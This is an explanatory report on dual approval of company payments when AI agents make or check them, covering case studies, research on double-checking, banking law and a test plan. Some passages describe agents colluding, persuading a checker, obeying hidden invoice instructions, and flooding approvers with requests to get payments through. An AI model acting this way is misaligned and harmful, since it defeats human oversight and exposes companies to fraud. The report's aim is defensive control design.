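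These counts again treat a request for confirmation as permission. A payment system that treated it as a refusal would probably stop more attacks. The counts also don't prove that the models' errors are related, because models that permit almost everything will inevitably make many of the same errors. They do show that adding checkers gives little protection when an attack works on nearly every model.

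The maker and checker could also collude, which is a different risk from making the same mistake separately. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a review of 317 works, lists collusion between agents among the risks of letting them carry out transactions. Jing's experiments exclude collusion, and Wu and colleagues say their method does not show resistance to it. A company therefore has little basis for estimating how often it would happen.

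Two agents can defeat the control without colluding. The maker might send the checker a persuasive explanation, or both might read an invoice that contains a hidden instruction to approve it. The company can reduce the risk of persuasion by blocking messages between the agents. The checker should get the payment details from the stored record and the invoice from where the company received it. Hidden instructions in the invoice could still reach both agents, so fixed code should also compare the payee's account with an independently confirmed record.

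### Letting an AI refuse but not approve

A company can let an AI checker veto payments without counting its approval towards k. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two people must still approve each payment, and the release service must confirm that the AI has not vetoed it.

The difference matters most when an attacker learns how to fool the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each person wrongly approves 10% of fraudulent payments, that the AI also wrongly accepts 10%, and that the people's errors are independent.

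| Rule | Fraud that gets through if the AI's errors are independent | Fraud that gets through if the attacker can always fool the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve | 1% | 1% |
| One person and the AI must approve | 1% | 10% |
| Two people must approve, and the AI can veto | 0.1% | 1% |

If the AI replaces one of two human approvers, an attacker who can always fool it has to get past only one person. If it can only veto payments that both people have approved, the attacker still has to get past both. This protection depends on people checking as carefully as they would without the AI. If each person wrongly approved 40% of fraudulent payments because they expected the AI to catch them, 1.6% would get through even with a working AI, more than with two careful people and no AI. With these figures, the veto helps as long as each person misses less than about 32% of fraudulent payments.

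The checker will sometimes delay good payments. If it vetoed them at the rates at which Kodathala and colleagues' models refused harmless requests, a company that makes 40 payments a day would see between about one and six mistaken vetoes a day. At six a day, staff could learn to dismiss vetoes without reading them, so the company should test the checker on past payments before letting it veto new ones.

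The company also has to decide who can clear a veto. If the people who approved the payment can dismiss the veto with one click, it is only a warning. If nobody can clear it, an attacker could block payments to suppliers by adding suspicious words to their invoices. The company could require a third person, who has not approved the payment, to call the supplier and record a reason before releasing it. The system should label a veto differently from a human denial, which may be based on information unavailable to any model.

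If the AI service does not respond, the payment should wait for the same third person. Whoever controls the paying agent should not be able to change the checker's prompt, model or settings. The release service should check for a veto on every route to the bank.

Some payments are too small or too urgent for two people to review. A company may reasonably let an AI check be the only review of these payments if it limits the size of each one, the daily total and the account's balance. It should record them as exempt from human approval, because recording the AI as the second approver would make the records show dual control over payments that no person had checked.

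## What human approvers catch and miss

A record of two human approvals shows that two people pressed "Approve", but not that either would have stopped a bad payment. Software can enforce the number of approvers exactly, but the protection each one adds depends on what they look at and whether they judge the payment independently. Two mistakes at Citi show how little protection approvers can add.

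### Citibank's Revlon transfer

In August 2020, Citibank was the go-between for the cosmetics company Revlon and its lenders. It had to pass on 7.8 million dollars of interest, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). Instead it sent about 900 million dollars and paid off loans that were not due for another three years.

The federal district court in Manhattan explained how this happened in its February 2021 decision. Some lenders were exchanging their loans for new ones, and Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to pay only the interest. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then redirect the principal to an internal "wash account" so that the money stayed in the bank. The bank's manual told them to enter that account in three fields, but the maker filled in only one.

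Citibank required three people to handle such a transaction, and the court described the part each of them played:

- The maker, who worked for a contractor in India, believed that filling in the field labelled "principal" was enough to keep the principal in the bank.
- The checker, a colleague at the same contractor, reviewed the entry and believed the same thing.
- The approver, a Citibank manager in Delaware, received an email saying that the principal was set to go to the wash account. He shared the misunderstanding and replied that the transaction looked good.

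When the checker carried out the final step, Flexcube warned him that money would leave the bank but did not show how much. He expected the interest to leave, so he continued.

The transaction satisfied the rule because three different people had handled it. Nobody stole a password, skipped a step or edited the payment after approval. A payment digest would also have matched, because the software ran the settings they approved. All three checked those settings without seeing the result they would produce. If the screen had shown $900 million leaving the bank next to the expected $7.8 million, any of them could have caught the mistake without understanding Flexcube.

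### The 81 trillion dollar credit

In January 2024, Kayhan told Citi's business customers that a checker can spot typing errors in transfer amounts. Three months later, a checker at Citi missed an $81 trillion error.

The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report, explains that sanctions screening had blocked four payments totaling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Citi soon cleared the payments, but they stayed stuck in its system, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen started with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official checked the entry and missed the error, and Citi processed the entry the next morning.

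A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared. Citi reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank. According to *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), Citi said that a payment of that size could not have gone out and that its other controls would have stopped the funds. That is plausible, because the credit was more than 500 times the bank's market value, which Lake puts at about $150 billion. A simple rule that rejected impossibly large amounts would have caught the error that the checker missed.

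The two approvers looked at the transaction and missed the error. A third employee, who was not an approver, caught it by looking at the balances, where it was obvious.

Citi had 10 near misses of a billion dollars or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal report described by The Irish Times. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but gets the money back. These figures don't show what share of errors checkers miss, because they leave out the errors that checkers stopped. The same is true of the two cases above, which are known only because the checks failed.

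### Experiments on bribery

The staff in both Citi cases were honest. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested whether a second person makes dishonesty less likely. He had 192 participants in Munich play ten rounds of a bribery game with the same anonymous partners. A player acting as a client could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 units. The official could reject it, or accept three times its value and then decide whether to do the client a favour. The favour gave the client 16 units and cost the official 4 and the public 24. If the official accepted a bribe of 5 and did the favour, the client and the official therefore each gained 11 units.

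In some groups one official decided alone, and in others two had to agree. If the two disagreed, they chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute. If they disagreed even after that, the honest option applied automatically, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. Two officials deciding independently at the 25% rate would both have gone along about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). Schikora attributes the difference to pairs being better than individuals at working out that cooperating with the client paid off over ten rounds. Pairs were more corrupt than individuals only when the bribe was large. For bribes below 5 units, they were, if anything, slightly more honest.

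Other experiments had mixed results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared China and Germany and found more corruption when groups decided, among both bribe payers and bribe takers. In *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), adding a second person on the briber's side made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

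The nearest equivalent in the furniture company, though a loose one, would be a finance manager and a treasurer who approve a supplier's inflated invoices month after month and share the proceeds. Schikora's officials could not be caught, because he replaced the risk of detection with a fixed cost, and each knew that the other gained from the same deal. A treasurer whose colleague offers a share has to consider that refusing and reporting it may be safer. The experiments give good reason not to treat two approvers' honesty as independent, though they do not show that dual control increases payment fraud. A company can weaken the repeated relationship by changing which approvers work together.

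### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals offer better evidence on honest mistakes, because many require two nurses to check a drug before giving it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, only three were randomised, one of them in a simulation. Only one of the three good-quality studies linked double-checking to fewer errors. Nurses carried out the second check for 52% to 97% of doses, depending on the study. Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say that two checkers do better than one.

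*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that favoured two checkers, with 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines under double-checking and 2.98 under single-checking. The double-checking rate was 29% lower, but the researchers who measured it doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

The most useful study for payments is probably *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but rarely independently. In most cases, the second nurse already knew the first one's answer and confirmed it. Errors were no less frequent or serious with these "primed" checks than with a single check. A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

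Errors were less common and less serious when nurses double-checked voluntarily, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study. This may be because people check better when they have a reason to. The study didn't assign these checks at random, though, so the nurses who chose to do them may have been more careful or less busy.

In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the double-check could have stopped 29 errors made while ordering or preparing a drug, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a completed record of a check does not prove that two people thought about it independently. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles to double-checking.

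The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American charity, disagrees with those who would give up on double-checks. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, it accepts that high-quality studies are lacking but argues that hospitals should still use independent double-checks judiciously. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because most of the research covers checks that were not independent or does not report whether they were.

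Checking a payment should be easier than checking a dose of medicine, because a payment can usually wait an hour and software can compare most of its details with a stored record. But the check is usually primed, because the finance manager sees the clerk's entry before she looks at the invoice, and the treasurer sees that the finance manager has already approved. The check on an AI agent's payment is also primed if the request opens with the agent's explanation of why the payment is correct.

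### How much a second approver adds

Two people can make the same errors, just as two models can. If each person misses 30% of bad payments, both miss 9% when they check independently and 30% when the second always copies the first. If the second copies the first on a share c of payments and checks the rest independently, the share of bad payments that both miss is 0.3 × (c + 0.3 × (1 − c)).

| How often each later checker copies | Two checkers miss | Three checkers miss |
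|---|---|---|
| Never | 9% | 2.7% |
| Half the time | 19.5% | 12.7% |
| Always | 30% | 30% |

Two independent checkers do better than three who copy half the time, and they cost a third less. So a company with two approvers and a poor detection rate should find out whether the second one is checking before it hires a third.

Checkers can also become less careful when they know someone else is checking. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes* mentions this diffusion of responsibility as an objection to double-checking. If relying on each other raises each person's miss rate from 30% to 55%, they will both miss about 30% of errors (0.55 × 0.55), even if neither copies the other's decision. That is about the same share that one approver would miss working alone.

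### What 300 approvals a day leave time for

At 30 seconds each, 300 approvals a day take two and a half hours, or five hours of staff time if the rule requires two people. In 30 seconds, a checker can compare an account number with an invoice, but cannot call the supplier or ask the warehouse whether the timber arrived. If each approval took 6.4 minutes, as a hospital double-check does, 300 approvals would take 32 hours.

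Approvers also get little practice at refusing payments. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, a person who reviews 300 a day sees a bad one every three or four working days. Someone who approves every payment without reading it is right 99.9% of the time, and the approval records don't distinguish that person from a careful approver.

AI agents can make this worse because they can produce requests much faster than people can read them. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill checked seven of the agent runtimes in their audit, and none limited how many approval requests an agent could send within a run. They also simulated an agent that floods its approver with requests. The flood succeeded 45% to 60% of the time even against their own gateway, which caps the number of waiting requests, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after repeated refusals. The approver was again simulated, so the percentages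 are not reliable estimates for people, but the limits are easy to copy.

### Getting a real second check

A company can make the second approval more effective in several ways. The table shows how each might have affected the two Citi mistakes. These are judgements, since nobody can rerun either event.

| Change | Revlon transfer | 81 trillion dollar credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sending approvers fewer requests | Unlikely to help, because all three misunderstood the software | Might have helped, if haste was the cause |
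| Checking against independent evidence | Would have worked, if someone had compared the total leaving the bank with the interest due | Would have worked, since the original payments came to 280 dollars |
| Hiding the first decision | Unlikely to help, because the approver shared the mistaken belief | Might have helped |
| Re-entering key fields | Would have worked for the total, but not for the settings | Would have worked, if the field had started blank |
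| Planting errors | Could have exposed the misunderstanding beforehand | Could have exposed the weak check beforehand |

#### Fewer requests

Kayhan suggests limiting approval to certain types and sizes of transaction to keep the volume manageable. Suppose the company exempts small payments to supplier accounts it has paid before, and this removes 240 of the 300 daily requests. The approver can then spend two and a half minutes on each of the remaining 60 without working longer.

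Whether this stops more fraud depends on how much of the fraud is in the exempt group. Suppose 80 of every 100 bad payments are among the 60 that still need approval, and the extra time cuts the miss rate on those from 30% to 10%. Then 8 of them get through, plus all 20 in the exempt group, for a total of 28, compared with 30 if approvers reviewed everything quickly. But 20 of the 28 are now small, and the limits on exempt payments cap the loss. If 30 of every 100 bad payments were in the exempt group, 37 would get through, and the company would have to decide whether many small losses are better than a few large ones.

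The hospital research gives workload and interruptions as reasons nurses skip checks. This is only indirect evidence that approvers with fewer payments to review catch more fraud.

#### Independent evidence

For a new or changed bank account, the best independent evidence is usually a call to the supplier on a number the company already had. An agent may instead seek confirmation through a channel the attacker controls. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill recount a red-team exercise in which two agents rightly distrusted an email claiming to come from their owner. The agents then asked whoever was using the owner's chat account to confirm that they were the owner, though that account might also have been compromised.

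A call takes perhaps five minutes, so it suits the few payments whose account details have changed, not all 300. It also confirms only what the caller asks about, so a supplier can confirm its account number without confirming that it is owed 40,000 pounds. A dishonest employee at the supplier can also confirm false information.

The $81 trillion credit supports the general idea, since the employee with different information caught the error that the checker with the same information had missed. One incident cannot show how often this works, so the main argument for it is the earlier point about approvers who all read the same false record.

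#### Hiding the first decision

The system can send the payment to both approvers at the same time and keep each decision hidden until both have answered. Sending the request to the treasurer only after the finance manager has approved it would reveal the approval, even if the screen did not show it. An agent's explanation should also stay hidden until the approver has recorded a decision.

The study of children's wards supports not priming checkers, because primed checks had no benefit there. It is weaker evidence that independent checks work, because the nurses did so few of them. Only three of the 13 studies in the review by Koyama and colleagues reported whether checks were independent or primed, so the review offers little basis for comparing the two.

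The system should hide approvals while a request is open but show refusals once it has closed, so that approvers see an earlier refusal if the maker resubmits the payment.

#### Re-entering key fields

In blind re-entry, the approver types the amount and the payee's account number from the invoice without seeing what the maker typed, and the software compares the two entries. Much of the method's value is that the approver has to look at the invoice. If the maker and approver each mistype one account number in 200, independently of each other, both will mistype it for one payment in 40,000, and that payment will pass only if they make the same mistake.

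The field has to start blank. If Citi's checker had retyped the amount on the same backup screen, the field would already have contained the same 15 zeros. The company also has to choose fields that describe the result. Three people at Citibank could each have filled in Flexcube's "principal" field correctly and agreed with one another, but nobody would have typed 900 million if asked for the total to be sent.

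Re-entry doesn't catch a forged invoice, because both people copy the same false number from it. The argument for re-entry is based on reasoning and the kind of error Citi made, so a company that adopts it should measure whether it catches more errors.

#### Planted errors

A company can measure detection by adding payments with known faults to the approvers' queue and counting how many they stop. Hospitals run similar exercises. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff worked through a simulated drug round with planted errors and hazards. The typical participant identified or avoided six of the eight, but only 55% noticed the wrong drug, 55% noticed the patient's recorded allergy, and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband didn't match the name in the records. The typical participant carried out only one of the seven steps of the double-check.

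The participants' jobs also affected what they noticed. Physicians were more likely to spot the allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants paid more attention to expiry dates. A company might likewise catch more errors with a second approver from the purchasing department, who knows what timber costs, than with another accountant.

Planted payments should imitate the faults the company fears, such as a changed account, an extra zero, a duplicate invoice or an unknown supplier. Somebody outside the approval process should keep a list of these payments. The release service should block everything on that list, even fully approved payments, and the payee's account should belong to the company in case the block fails.

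Small tests measure the catch rate imprecisely. If an approver stops 14 of 20 planted payments, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%. A company with 300 payments a day that plants three a day would reach 100 in about seven weeks. Planting many more a day would distort the result, because approvers who meet a fault every few minutes will look harder than usual. They may also start to assume that anything suspicious is a test.

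A company can measure how much a second approver adds by showing both approvers the same planted payments. Suppose each misses 30 out of 100. If they were checking independently, they would be expected to miss about nine of the same payments. If they miss 25 of the same ones, the second approver is stopping only five payments that the first let through. The second approver may be copying the first, or both may find the same faults hard to see. To find out which, the company can hide the first decision from the second approver for half the planted payments. If they share fewer misses in that half, the second approver was copying. Otherwise, the approvers need different information.

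## Regulation, contracts and who bears the loss

If a bad payment gets past the approvers and nobody can recover the money, the company, its bank or a software supplier bears the loss. Who bears it depends heavily on the company's agreement with its bank, as well as on how well the company designed its approvals. Regulators and payment networks also require or recommend separating makers from checkers, but they wrote most of these rules with employees in mind.

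### Swift's rules for its users

Swift sets security rules for every institution that uses its network. According to Swift's *Understand Controls*, users must implement its mandatory controls, carry out an independent assessment and report their compliance every year.

Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework 2025* (2026) lists a control that requires users to set up accounts according to "need-to-know access, least privilege, and separation of duties". More specifically, Swift's 2022 guidance, which the compliance website Securitm reproduces, bars the same person from both submitting and approving transactions. But Swift warns against using the guidance as an "audit checklist", so an institution can try to show that it separates duties in some other way.

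A second control requires users to keep outgoing payments within the bounds of their normal business. According to Securitm's copy of the 2022 guidance, users can do this by holding payments above a set amount for further approval. *Swift Customer Security Programme (CSP)*, a guide from the payments software company Bottomline, lists both controls as mandatory for 2026.

Swift is stricter with companies that sell software for connecting to its network. Under Swift's *Security Conformance Requirements v2024* (2023), separation of duties and the four-eyes principle (another name for dual control) "must be enforced" for sensitive operations, including submitting and approving transactions. The document describes a check that reports whether an operator's roles would let them both create and approve a transaction. This check would detect one login with both roles, but not one person using two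 colleagues' passwords. Swift relies on vendors to report their own compliance and on customers to confirm it. Swift's *Security Conformance Requirements V2026* (2026), completed for an IBM product, notes that Swift does not independently verify either.

BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026* explains that the programs customers use to send automated payments, including API clients, must now meet basic security standards that were previously only recommended. The German security firm usd lists separation of duties among the controls that now apply to these programs.

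A program that does not connect directly to Swift may fall outside the rules. Akram's *SWIFT CSP 2026* gives the example of a digital-asset application that only generates instructions and sends them through an existing Swift interface, which may be out of scope if it does not share a server, credentials or transaction rights with a covered component. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that connects directly to Swift would probably be covered, while one that proposes payments in the accounting system might not be. The control on separation of duties does not mention AI agents, and guidance about "the same individual" does not settle whether a program can be the second party.

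### Bank examiners and other regulators

FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* (August 2021) advises American banks on controlling access to accounts and systems. It gives the example of a control that lets business customers "require more than one employee to authorize and approve certain transactions". An agent is not an employee, so a payment that an agent proposes and one person approves does not literally fit this description.

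The guidance also warns that a single authentication factor, such as a password, has proved inadequate for high-risk transactions, even when combined with other safeguards. Banks have identified these transactions by their amount, volume and reversibility, and by the likelihood and effect of fraud. A large supplier payment would often qualify as high-risk.

Another passage suggests that banks compare the controls on customers who log in directly with the controls on outside services that customers allow into their accounts, including through APIs. A bank that made the same comparison for its customers' own programs would notice if its API skipped an approval that its website required.

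The Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2021 technology-risk guidelines apply "never alone" and segregation-of-duties principles to staff access, so that no one can perform sensitive system functions alone. In November 2025, the authority proposed separate guidelines on AI risk that would also cover AI agents. After the Punjab National Bank fraud, India's central bank pressed banks to link SWIFT to their core systems.

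The Securities Exchange Act places a broader duty on American companies with publicly traded shares to keep internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that "transactions are executed in accordance with management's general or specific authorization". The Act does not require two people to approve every payment, and a general authorisation could allow an agent to pay approved bills up to a limit. But management would struggle to show that it had authorised payments through an API route it did not know about. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, management must also assess its controls over financial reporting every year, so a bypass path can be a problem even if no one has used it to steal.

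| Rule or guidance | Mentions APIs or service accounts? | Mentions AI agents? | Technical enforcement or procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Controls Framework's text of Swift's control on separation of duties | No, but the 2026 rules apply it to API clients | No | Mandatory result, with some choice of method |
| Swift's requirements for software vendors | API calls and accounts used by programs | No | The software must support enforcement |
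| FFIEC's guidance for American banks | Both | No | Examples of good practice, with no new requirements |
| Singapore's 2021 guidelines | APIs | No | Recommended practice, not binding law |
| India's measures after the bank fraud | A link between two systems | No | A technical link, with daily comparison where it was missing |
| American law on listed companies' accounting controls | No | No | Reasonable assurance, by any suitable method |

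### How Article 4A allocates the loss

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for American business, decides who bears the loss from an unauthorised business wire. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert published by an American law firm in June 2026, explains that all 50 states and the District of Columbia have adopted it in substantially the same form. The bank generally bears the loss unless it can shift it to the customer. A court can work through the rules in this order:

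1. Did the customer authorise the payment, or does the law of agency bind the customer to it? If so, the customer pays.
2. If not, had the bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure for verifying payments? If they had not, the bank bears the loss.
3. Was the procedure commercially reasonable? If it was not, the bank bears the loss.
4. Can the bank prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and the customer's written instructions? If it can, the loss normally moves to the customer.
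5. Can the customer prove that the thief did not get in through its staff, its systems or information it controlled? If it can, the loss returns to the bank.

The requirement for an agreement matters to companies that collect approvals in their own software. If the furniture company were American, the approvals that the finance manager and treasurer give in the accounting system would not by themselves be part of the security procedure, because the bank never agreed to check them. A thief who sent the bank a properly authenticated instruction without those approvals could leave the company with the loss. The company could instead agree with the bank on dual control at the bank's end. It could also instruct the bank in writing to refuse any payment above a certain amount that lacks a second authoriser, and ask the bank to confirm that it can follow the instruction.

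To decide whether a procedure is reasonable, the court considers the customer's wishes, its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use. The procedure does not have to be the best available.

Security procedures do not usually help a company whose employees are deceived into authorising a payment. If a false email about the timber supplier's account fools the clerk and both approvers, the company will usually bear the loss, although it can try to recover the money from the thief.

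### The customer that declined dual control

In March 2010, a thief stole $440,000 from Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers until their purchases closed. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (Wollman, 2014), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, left the loss with the company.

BancorpSouth protected the company's account with passwords and software that recognised employees' computers. The bank also offered daily transfer limits and dual control. The company declined both and signed a waiver of dual control.

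In November 2009, after a warning about online fraud, the company asked whether the bank could limit wires to foreign banks. The bank said it could not block only foreign wires and again recommended dual control. A director at the company declined, saying one employee was often alone in the office and dual control would be difficult "unless we all shared pass words". Four months later, a thief used a virus to obtain an employee's login and imitate that employee's computer, then had the bank send the money to Cyprus.

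The court accepted evidence suggesting that a password and a recognised computer might no longer have been enough by 2010. But it also counted the dual control that the bank had offered and the customer had declined. Article 4A allows this if the customer agreed in writing to be bound by payments made under the procedure it chose instead. With dual control included, the court found the bank's security commercially reasonable.

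The company argued that it had too few employees for dual control. The court rejected this because two full-time employees were already authorised to make payments, and the second could approve a payment hours after the first entered it. The company usually knew its closing dates in advance and could have authorised more staff.

The company also argued that reasonable security required a person at the bank to check every payment for fraud. Article 4A does not require this, and the bank had about 400,000 checking-account customers. The request about foreign wires did not help the company either, because the court treated it as a question rather than an instruction.

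Wollman reasoned that two employees at one company would rarely fall for the same scam. This reasoning is sensible for a virus that arrives by email, but weaker if both logins are in one trust domain. He also pointed out that a thief with only one login would create a pending payment that staff did not recognise, which could alert them to the break-in.

The company may have had to pay the bank's legal fees on top of losing the stolen money. Its contract required it to cover those fees in some disputes, and the appeals court revived the bank's claim for them.

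Two years earlier, another federal appeals court had ruled for the customer in *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank*. The bank asked security questions on nearly every payment, which gave malware more chances to record the answers, and nobody acted when its system flagged the thefts as risky. A bank can therefore lose even if the customer agreed to its procedure. Both cases concerned people logging in to a bank's website, not programs using an API.

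### If the customer chose an API path without approval

No court appears to have decided how this reasoning applies to a customer that used an API path that requires no approval, such as Mercury's direct send. The answer would probably depend on what the customer knew, what it signed and whether approval was practical.

Suppose a bank offers one API path that waits for approval and one that pays immediately. A customer chooses the second and agrees in writing to be bound by payments sent through it, and a thief later steals its API key. This is close to Choice Escrow's position, and the customer would probably bear the loss if the approval path suited its business.

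The key and a list of permitted internet addresses resemble the password and recognised computer in that case. FFIEC's guidance describes matching internet addresses as insecure and ineffective when used alone, though a bank can combine it with other controls. The bank would therefore have good reason to also rely on the approval path it had offered, as BancorpSouth relied on dual control.

The argument is weaker against the marketplace that promises thousands of sellers their money within seconds. Choice Escrow could plan its payments around closing dates, but a person cannot approve the marketplace's payments in time. If a court found the approval path unsuitable for this customer, the bank would have to show that its remaining controls, such as the key, the address list and any transfer limits, were reasonable.

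If a company turns on two-person approval in its bank's settings and nobody explains that the API ignores it, the company could argue that the agreed procedure included dual control and that the bank failed to follow it. Choice Escrow lost as an informed customer that had twice declined dual control, so its case does not settle this question.

The bank might answer that its API documentation described the exception. Choice Escrow's contract did not name the device-recognition software, but the court still treated it as agreed. Every customer had to register for the software, and the contract referred to the bank's user manual and help screens. API documentation could similarly become part of the agreement if the contract refers to it. If two pages of that documentation conflict, the bank would find it harder to show what the customer agreed to.

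A customer would probably struggle to prove a bank's bad faith when the whole process is automatic. Wollman explained that the good-faith test concerns the parts of a transfer left to the bank's discretion, so it covers less when software handles the transfer. He distinguished an earlier case in which a bank had allowed $5 million of overdrafts on an account that usually had a zero balance. If an agent submits many payments that the account cannot cover, the customer might have a better argument than Choice Escrow had.

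Many companies that offer payment APIs are not banks and pass instructions to a partner bank. A customer's rights against such a provider may depend mainly on the contract between them. Before using an API path, a company should ask for written answers about which approvals apply to that path and who bears the loss if someone steals a key.

### Payments by an agent within or beyond its mandate

Suppose an American company tells its agent to pay no more than $10,000, but the agent's key has no limit and the agent pays a supplier $40,000. The bank sees a valid key and knows nothing about the instruction. Goodwin considers the question of liability between a customer and its financial institution largely settled. A customer who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the resulting payments unless the institution knew that the customer had withdrawn permission, or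 the institution failed to follow its own security procedures.

A limit in an agent's prompt therefore gives the customer little protection against the bank, though it may support a claim against the agent's provider. A limit that the bank agreed to enforce gives more protection, because the bank can pass the loss to the customer only if it followed the agreed procedure.

Goodwin's alert applies existing rules to agents but cites no court decision about a payment made by an agent. These rules seem to cover disputes over such payments, but judges may still have to decide how they apply when an agent follows an instruction hidden in an invoice.

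Agents might also make it easier for banks to rely on the first step of Article 4A. Wollman noted that banks can rarely prove that a customer authorised a disputed payment, because they usually cannot tell who sent the message. If a company has created a separate key for its agent, the bank's records may show that the payment came from a program the company authorised to make payments, but they would not show whether that payment was within the agent's mandate.

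Goodwin explains that American law presumes a consumer's bank transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. Credit-card customers can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The merchant usually bears the loss when such a dispute succeeds.

The law is less settled between the user and the company that provides the agent. The outcome depends on what the user asked for, what the agent understood and what records exist. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves the user one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The user might argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, while the provider could point out that the agent followed every preference the user selected.

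Card networks have begun to write rules for agent payments. According to Goodwin, Visa requires providers to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Visa's rules name agents and require technical controls, but they cover card payments, not bank transfers. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. A provider that follows the networks' rules is probably protected from their penalties, but not from a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

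Goodwin recommends that providers record what the user authorised, pause for confirmation before riskier payments, and make any withdrawal of authority take effect before the next transaction. An approval tied to the exact payment would supply much of this record. A business customer can also ask the provider to accept, by contract, losses from payments outside the agreed limits.

### European rules for corporate payments

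European law generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments. The payer must provide at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). One person can provide both, so this is not dual control. For remote payments, the approval must also match the amount and payee.

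Banks may skip this authentication for businesses that pay through dedicated systems unavailable to consumers, if the national regulator is satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. A company's server can therefore send payments to its bank without a person authenticating each one. The company and its bank decide whether anyone must approve the payments.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which lawmakers have agreed to replace, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment. The bank's record that someone used the customer's credentials does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. In American law, Article 4A can make an unauthorised payment binding on the customer if the bank followed a reasonable procedure that the customer had agreed to.

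However, European businesses can agree to give up some of these protections, including the rules on proof and on the customer's share of the loss. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, but does not let banks remove these protections from the smallest businesses or charities. The furniture company should check its banking contract before assuming the bank would refund a payment made with a stolen key. If it gave up the usual protections, it could have to bear the loss, as Choice Escrow did.

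## Testing and auditing the control

A company may have to give its bank, auditor or insurer a signed statement that its approvals work. A year without a bad payment is weak evidence of this, because perhaps nobody tried to make one. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing internal controls at American listed companies, requires auditors to test a control directly rather than infer from an absence of errors that it works. It ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again.

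The most direct way to test payment approvals is to submit payments that the release service should refuse. The company should then compare the bank's records with the approvals, which can reveal payments that took a route nobody tested.

### Preparing the test system

The refusal tests should run in a copy of the payment system that uses the same code and approval rules as the live system but sends its instructions to a bank simulator. The copy needs its own keys, and its network should block the real bank's address. In one of Jing's experiments, two test commands reached the live installation through a shared network path and deleted a protected file. A monitoring check detected the deletion and Jing restored the file, but a company might not recover money that a test sent by mistake.

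The first test payment should succeed. The tester enters the £40,000 timber payment as the clerk, approves it from the finance manager's and treasurer's test accounts, and confirms that the simulator receives exactly one instruction. Without this step, a release service that refused everything would pass every refusal test. Jing's system had a similar fault. An undefined variable caused an error in two parts of the program, and the error handling turned each error into a refusal, which made the system look stricter when those parts were not working at all.

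The copy should also hold a realistic number of old records, because a test on an empty log would not show whether searches become slow enough to cause timeouts. In Jing's original design, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds in a log of 50,000 lines, which a few hundred decisions a day would produce within a month or two. A redesigned search took less than one millisecond.

### Tests that must end in refusal

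Each test starts from the successful payment and changes one thing. The rule is 2-of-3, and the eligible approvers are the finance manager, the treasurer and the director. The clerk is the maker unless the table lists a different one.

| Test | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| **k − 1 approvals.** Only the finance manager approves. | Pending, awaiting_approval | The approval record and the reply to the release request |
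| **One approver twice.** The finance manager approves on her laptop and her phone. | Pending, duplicate_approver | Both attempts, showing the same principal |
| **The maker approves.** The finance manager enters the payment, then she and the treasurer approve it. | Pending, with only the treasurer's approval counted | The identities of the maker and both approvers |
| **Expired approval.** Two people approve, and one approval expires before release. | Pending, approval_expired | The expiry time and the release service's clock reading |
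| **Changed payee.** Two people approve, then the clerk's login changes the payee's account. | Pending, with no approvals counted | The payment digests before and after the change |
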